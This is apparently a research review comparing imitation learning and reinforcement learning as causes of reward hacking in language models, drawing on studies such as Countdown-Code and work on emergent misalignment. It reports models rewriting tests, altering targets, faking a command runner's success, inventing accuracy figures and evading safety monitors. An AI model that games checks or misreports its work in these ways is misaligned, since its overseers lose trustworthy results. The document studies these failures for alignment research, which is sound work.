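The bell curve matters because even a very strict penalty can fail when the score has occasional enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². A policy could make errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time, which would add at least 10 points to its average score with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Making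 errors above a million happen 1 time in 100,000 would also add at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true quality stays the same.

Imitating past successes does not avoid this problem. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors in a score are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, attempts selected for extremely high scores are on average no better than unselected ones. Bounded scores, such as pass or fail, avoid this particular failure. The two reward models they examined also seemed to have light tails, and when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can keep improving true quality. This is only partly reassuring, because real errors are probably not independent of quality.

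Even with a pass/fail score, training can turn out differently from what the theory of the penalty suggests. If a correct answer and a wrong one both pass, the ideal penalised policy raises their probabilities by the same factor, so the share of passing answers that are wrong stays as it was in the base policy. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) compared this ideal with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem.

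At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the average rose to 16%, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The problems share one network, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes the network less likely to give it on others, and accepting it has the opposite effect. With separate parameters for each problem, the pattern disappeared. The base policy's cheating rate therefore doesn't reliably predict the trained policy's, and a flaw that works across many tasks is more dangerous than an equally common set of unrelated flaws.

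## How do the two kinds of training differ in experiments on cheating?

If imitation is the safer way to train, a model that copies mostly honest attempts should seldom cheat. If it then keeps learning from its own attempts, any cheating should spread slowly enough for people to notice. In 2022, Marks proposed testing both predictions in small simulated worlds, such as a tomato garden where the agent can use a bucket to cheat. Marks wanted to compare repeated imitation with other kinds of reinforcement learning, including training under a KL penalty.

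Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of how the two methods affect cheating. Researchers have run parts of it, mostly with language models that write code. A fair test would use the same starting model, tasks and score for both methods. It would also need to control the data, because a model can learn to cheat from examples under either method.

### A small dose of cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a test. It turned the number game Countdown into a small programming job. The model receives two files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the answer, and the other with a test that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or rig it. In one case, a model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failures it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed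 the target to 175.

During training, an attempt earned its reward by passing the test. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle but did not use this *true score* in training. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the test without solving the original puzzle.

The examples for imitation came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which made about 16,000 attempts. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer with no access to the true score would. About 1.2% of these were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on all 15,599 attempts and then trained them on new puzzles with the policy-gradient algorithm GRPO.

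The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, help to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method:

| Examples in the imitation stage | Cheating after imitation | Cheating after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation stage | – | Did not learn to cheat |
| Passing attempts, 1.2% of them cheats | Almost none | 96% |
| The same attempts without the cheats | Almost none | Almost none |

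Imitation alone led to little cheating. A model that copied the contaminated record perfectly would cheat 1.2% of the time, and the fine-tuned models started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach this model to cheat either; it learned to cheat only when it had both the examples and the reward. When the researchers removed the cheats before the imitation stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true score rose to about 0.78, the best result of any remedy they tried.

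A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. GRPO compared attempts at each puzzle in groups of eight. If the fine-tuned model cheated in 1.2% of attempts, about 9% of groups would include at least one attempt that cheated. If the model had also learned to cheat mainly when it was stuck, as o4-mini did, that attempt would often be the only one in its group to pass, and training would strongly reinforce the cheating.

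Cheating rose sharply within 100 training steps, and some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously been able to find. The second stage used reinforcement learning, so we cannot infer from this how fast cheating spreads under imitation. Researchers could find out by replacing that stage with repeated cloning of the model's own passing attempts. By the earlier tampering calculation, a model that initially cheated 1.2% of the time and solved half the puzzles honestly would cheat in most of its attempts after seven rounds. One round can involve thousands of attempts and hundreds of training steps, so a fair comparison of speed would count the attempts people had the chance to review.

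#### Differences between models

The pattern in the table did not hold for every model. Two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, even after imitating the contaminated record. Examples of cheating are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn to cheat, though they made cheating much more likely in several models.

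The examples may also affect how a model cheats. After imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted any answer. Qwen2.5-3B, which had no examples to copy, altered the puzzle instead, usually by changing its target. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the imitation stage, but the two models also differ in size.

In a further experiment, they fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. A higher share of cheats led to earlier cheating in all three small models they tested. In Llama 3.2 3B it affected only the speed, and cheating reached about 80% in each case. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly half when 10% or 20% were. This model had reached 60% with no imitation stage, so copying mostly correct solutions may have given it some protection,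 perhaps by making it succeed honestly more often, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

#### Stopping the cheating during reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to stop Qwen2.5-7B from cheating after it had imitated the contaminated record. Deducting points for detected cheating worked well, and the true score kept improving. This method requires a detector that runs on every attempt, but detection was easy here because any cheat has to alter a file. Telling the model not to touch the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter of two such instructions reduced the true score to zero.

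Another experiment used *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model about the loophole during training and remove that text afterwards. The model cheated in nearly every attempt during training and in almost none once the text was removed. The true score fell early in training and only partly recovered.

### When removing the cheats is not enough

Countdown-Code suggests the simple remedy of checking examples before training a model to imitate them. The check was exact because sums are easy to verify. Developers have no such test for most work, and even a filter that finds every cheating answer may leave something harmful in the remaining examples.

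Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They gave it programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program would fail and only a program written around that test would pass. They also told the model to pass the tests even if this meant handling particular inputs as special cases, and it cheated in 28% of attempts.

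To collect only honest answers, the researchers then sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones and used a language model to look for remaining cheats. They also checked the data by hand and found two or three cheats that the language model had missed. The final dataset had just 146 examples, all of which ended in an honest program.

Fine-tuning the model on this record had opposite effects depending on whether the examples kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. Cheating fell when they kept it. When the instruction was removed and nothing else changed, cheating on new problems of the same kind rose significantly. Both versions learned to copy the same honest answers, so the difference must come from what the model learned to associate with an ordinary request.

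Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning before the answers is the cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding code to work around the faulty tests but then wrote a correct program. Training without the instruction teaches the model to raise such ideas unprompted, and it sometimes acts on them.

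Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to it. Because this should work best between copies of the same model, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every case, though, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

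Several commenters suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would test the researchers' explanation more directly. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

This result is a problem for the safety case because the model was trained purely by imitation. Nobody rewarded it for passing tests, and every answer it copied was honest. But the attempts came from a model that had been trying to pass the tests at any cost, and the text still reflected some of that aim. In Countdown-Code, nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, so its honest attempts probably contained much less reasoning about how to pass at any cost. That may be why removing the cheats worked so well there. A developer who filters by outcome should also check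 how the source model was prompted.

Training on text that only describes cheating can also make a model cheat more or less often. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found this using documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat without demonstrating it. A filter that removes examples of cheating would let such documents through. Researchers at Anthropic also found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

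### Reinforcement learning with no cheats to copy

The gridworld experiments by Çağatan and Zhao test direct reward optimisation with no imitation of cheating beforehand. They presented small maps to language models as text. Each map has an observed score, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. These are the kind of worlds Marks had in mind, and they include the tomato garden.

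In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The hidden score always penalises crossing it, but the observed score does so only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, and there was no sign of the gap that appeared later. Training produced these approximate results:

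| World and model size | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

An agent that completed laps in Boat Race could have reached a hidden score of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the larger models got better at reaching the goal, which also raised the hidden score, but they took the forbidden shortcut when nobody was watching. The 14-billion-parameter runs in both worlds ended before training fully settled because of their cost.

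The models found the exploit almost immediately and hardly ever tried the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, they never completed a lap during training, so training could not reinforce it. Giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt and showing the model more of its own history did not change the outcome. Adding randomness either made no difference or made the model produce nonsense.

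Demonstrations might help here, because an agent that had first imitated completed laps would at least complete some itself. The experiment had no imitation group, so it does not show whether imitation would prevent the cheating or only delay it. Çağatan and Zhao only tested finished models in the tomato garden, where GPT-5-mini had an observed score of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents, without a language model, in Absent Supervisor, the tomato garden, two other small worlds and three simulated robot tasks. The researchers kept the learning algorithm, tasks and score the same and changed only which experiences the agent could learn from.

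Their method acts when an experience brings an unexpected reward:

1. It makes two temporary copies of the agent.
2. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
3. It predicts how well each copy would do, using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable.
4. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower that prediction.

Suppose an agent that has learned to water tomatoes puts on the bucket and gets a huge reward. A copy of the agent trained on this experience would spend its time wearing the bucket. That is worse than watering by the original agent's existing standards, so the experience never enters the training data.

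The agents learned to cheat without screening, but with it they did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true score. The method needs some experience without cheating to start from, and in the tomato garden the researchers also supplied a model of the world whose predictions the bucket could not distort. Even so, the result resembles the one from Countdown-Code, where reinforcement learning did not lead to cheating when cheating was kept out of its data.

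#### Two versions of a large model

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison for much larger models. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same architecture and pre-training data, then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman gave both models the same tools and office-like tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files.

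V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. One task required a trained prediction model and a report on its accuracy. R1-Zero read the checking script and found that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to save time.

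The comparison supports the view that reinforcement learning increases cheating, but Thaman calls it observational because the two models' post-training differed in many ways, including the data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also went through reinforcement learning, as part of a broader training process, and neither cheated on the standard tasks. On harder versions, where honest work took longer, Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 1.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 1.2%, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%.

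The environment also affects how often models cheat. When Thaman restricted access to files, added checks and protected the scoring code, the average rate of cheating across 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed nearly as many tasks as before.

### Does a model that learns one cheat learn others?

A model might learn a particular trick, such as rewriting a test file, or a more general tendency to do whatever scores well. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. They used another language model to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating.

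For Qwen2.5-7B, the cheating rate rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both training stages. The model had learned to rewrite tests in the number game, but on HumanEval it instead wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. Both stages were tested on the same problems, so reinforcement learning clearly caused most of the spread of cheating in this model.

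Imitation can also spread cheating to new tasks if the model sees enough of it. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on simple conversations in which an assistant gamed its instructions. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that many of these conversations had nothing to do with computers, yet the models still cheated in new tasks, including more realistic ones. Some of the models also misbehaved in other ways. Most of the training examples were deliberate cheats, compared with 1.2% in Countdown-Code, so the two studies' findings about imitation are compatible.

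EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures the ability to cheat separately from the inclination to do so. Its researchers fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. The same kind of imitation therefore taught both models how to cheat but made only one of them much inclined to do so unasked.

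### Does cheating lead to wider misbehaviour?

In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The first well-known example came from imitation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of them then gave malicious advice or said that humans should be enslaved.

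Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in November 2025, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Its researchers told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents. They then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, in other tests it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to be aligned. Varied safety training, inoculation prompting and preventing the cheating each reduced these effects.

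Outsiders cannot repeat that study exactly, because Anthropic has not released the model or the tasks. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version with four models and three known cheats. They tested all four models in two main ways. In one, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. In the other, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. They also ran a control with the same reinforcement learning but with the cheats disabled, to separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of reinforcement learning in general.

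The models usually learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In the runs that used only documents, the models that learned to cheat misbehaved in about 6% to 13% of cases on average. Much of this came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague, where one run misbehaved 65% of the time. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

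Part of the effect came from the documents. In two of the four models, misbehaviour rose after training on them, before reinforcement learning started. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. Comparing only the original models with the finished ones would have made the whole effect look like a result of reinforcement learning.

Golechha and colleagues also found a problem with the KL penalty, which keeps a model's text close to the base policy. With a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. This would have made the cheating harder to spot for a person monitoring the reasoning.

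#### Reinforcement learning without the documents

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and let two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, discover cheats during reinforcement learning. They used a wide range of coding tasks, some designed so that no single trick would always work. GPT-OSS still found one that did, which was to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before it began.

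Both models also cheated more on new tasks, especially ones that resembled their training. Yet they showed almost no wider misbehaviour, scoring close to zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study. The exception was a test about disrupting a monitor, which Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. During training, the researchers told the models that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned system, hoping that cheating anyway would make them misbehave more broadly. The models kept cheating, but their scores on the other tests hardly changed.

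The same two models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code, so imitation caused more misalignment than reinforcement learning in this comparison. But the data were very different, since insecure code can harm the person who asked for it, while most of the cheats only exploited an automatic score. The result shows that these models are capable of emergent misalignment, but it does not isolate the effect of the training method.

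Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to see it as a single trait of a malicious character. If so, documents with a more favourable message might protect the model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this idea by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, with a repaired version of the same problems as the control. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

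More extensive reinforcement learning can have worse effects. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, published by Anthropic researchers in August 2026, describes a model the size of Claude Opus trained on 80 real training environments that the researchers knew a model could exploit. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. It seems to have learned to pursue a high score by harmful means, without the longer-term goals that would make deceptive alignment possible.

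None of these studies seems to include a model trained to imitate the same cheating. Researchers could create one by recording the attempts that reinforcement learning rewarded and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on them. If the copy misbehaved as widely as the model trained by reinforcement learning, the behaviour in the data would be enough to explain the wider misbehaviour. If it cheated as often but behaved well elsewhere, the process of learning through reward would be the more likely cause.
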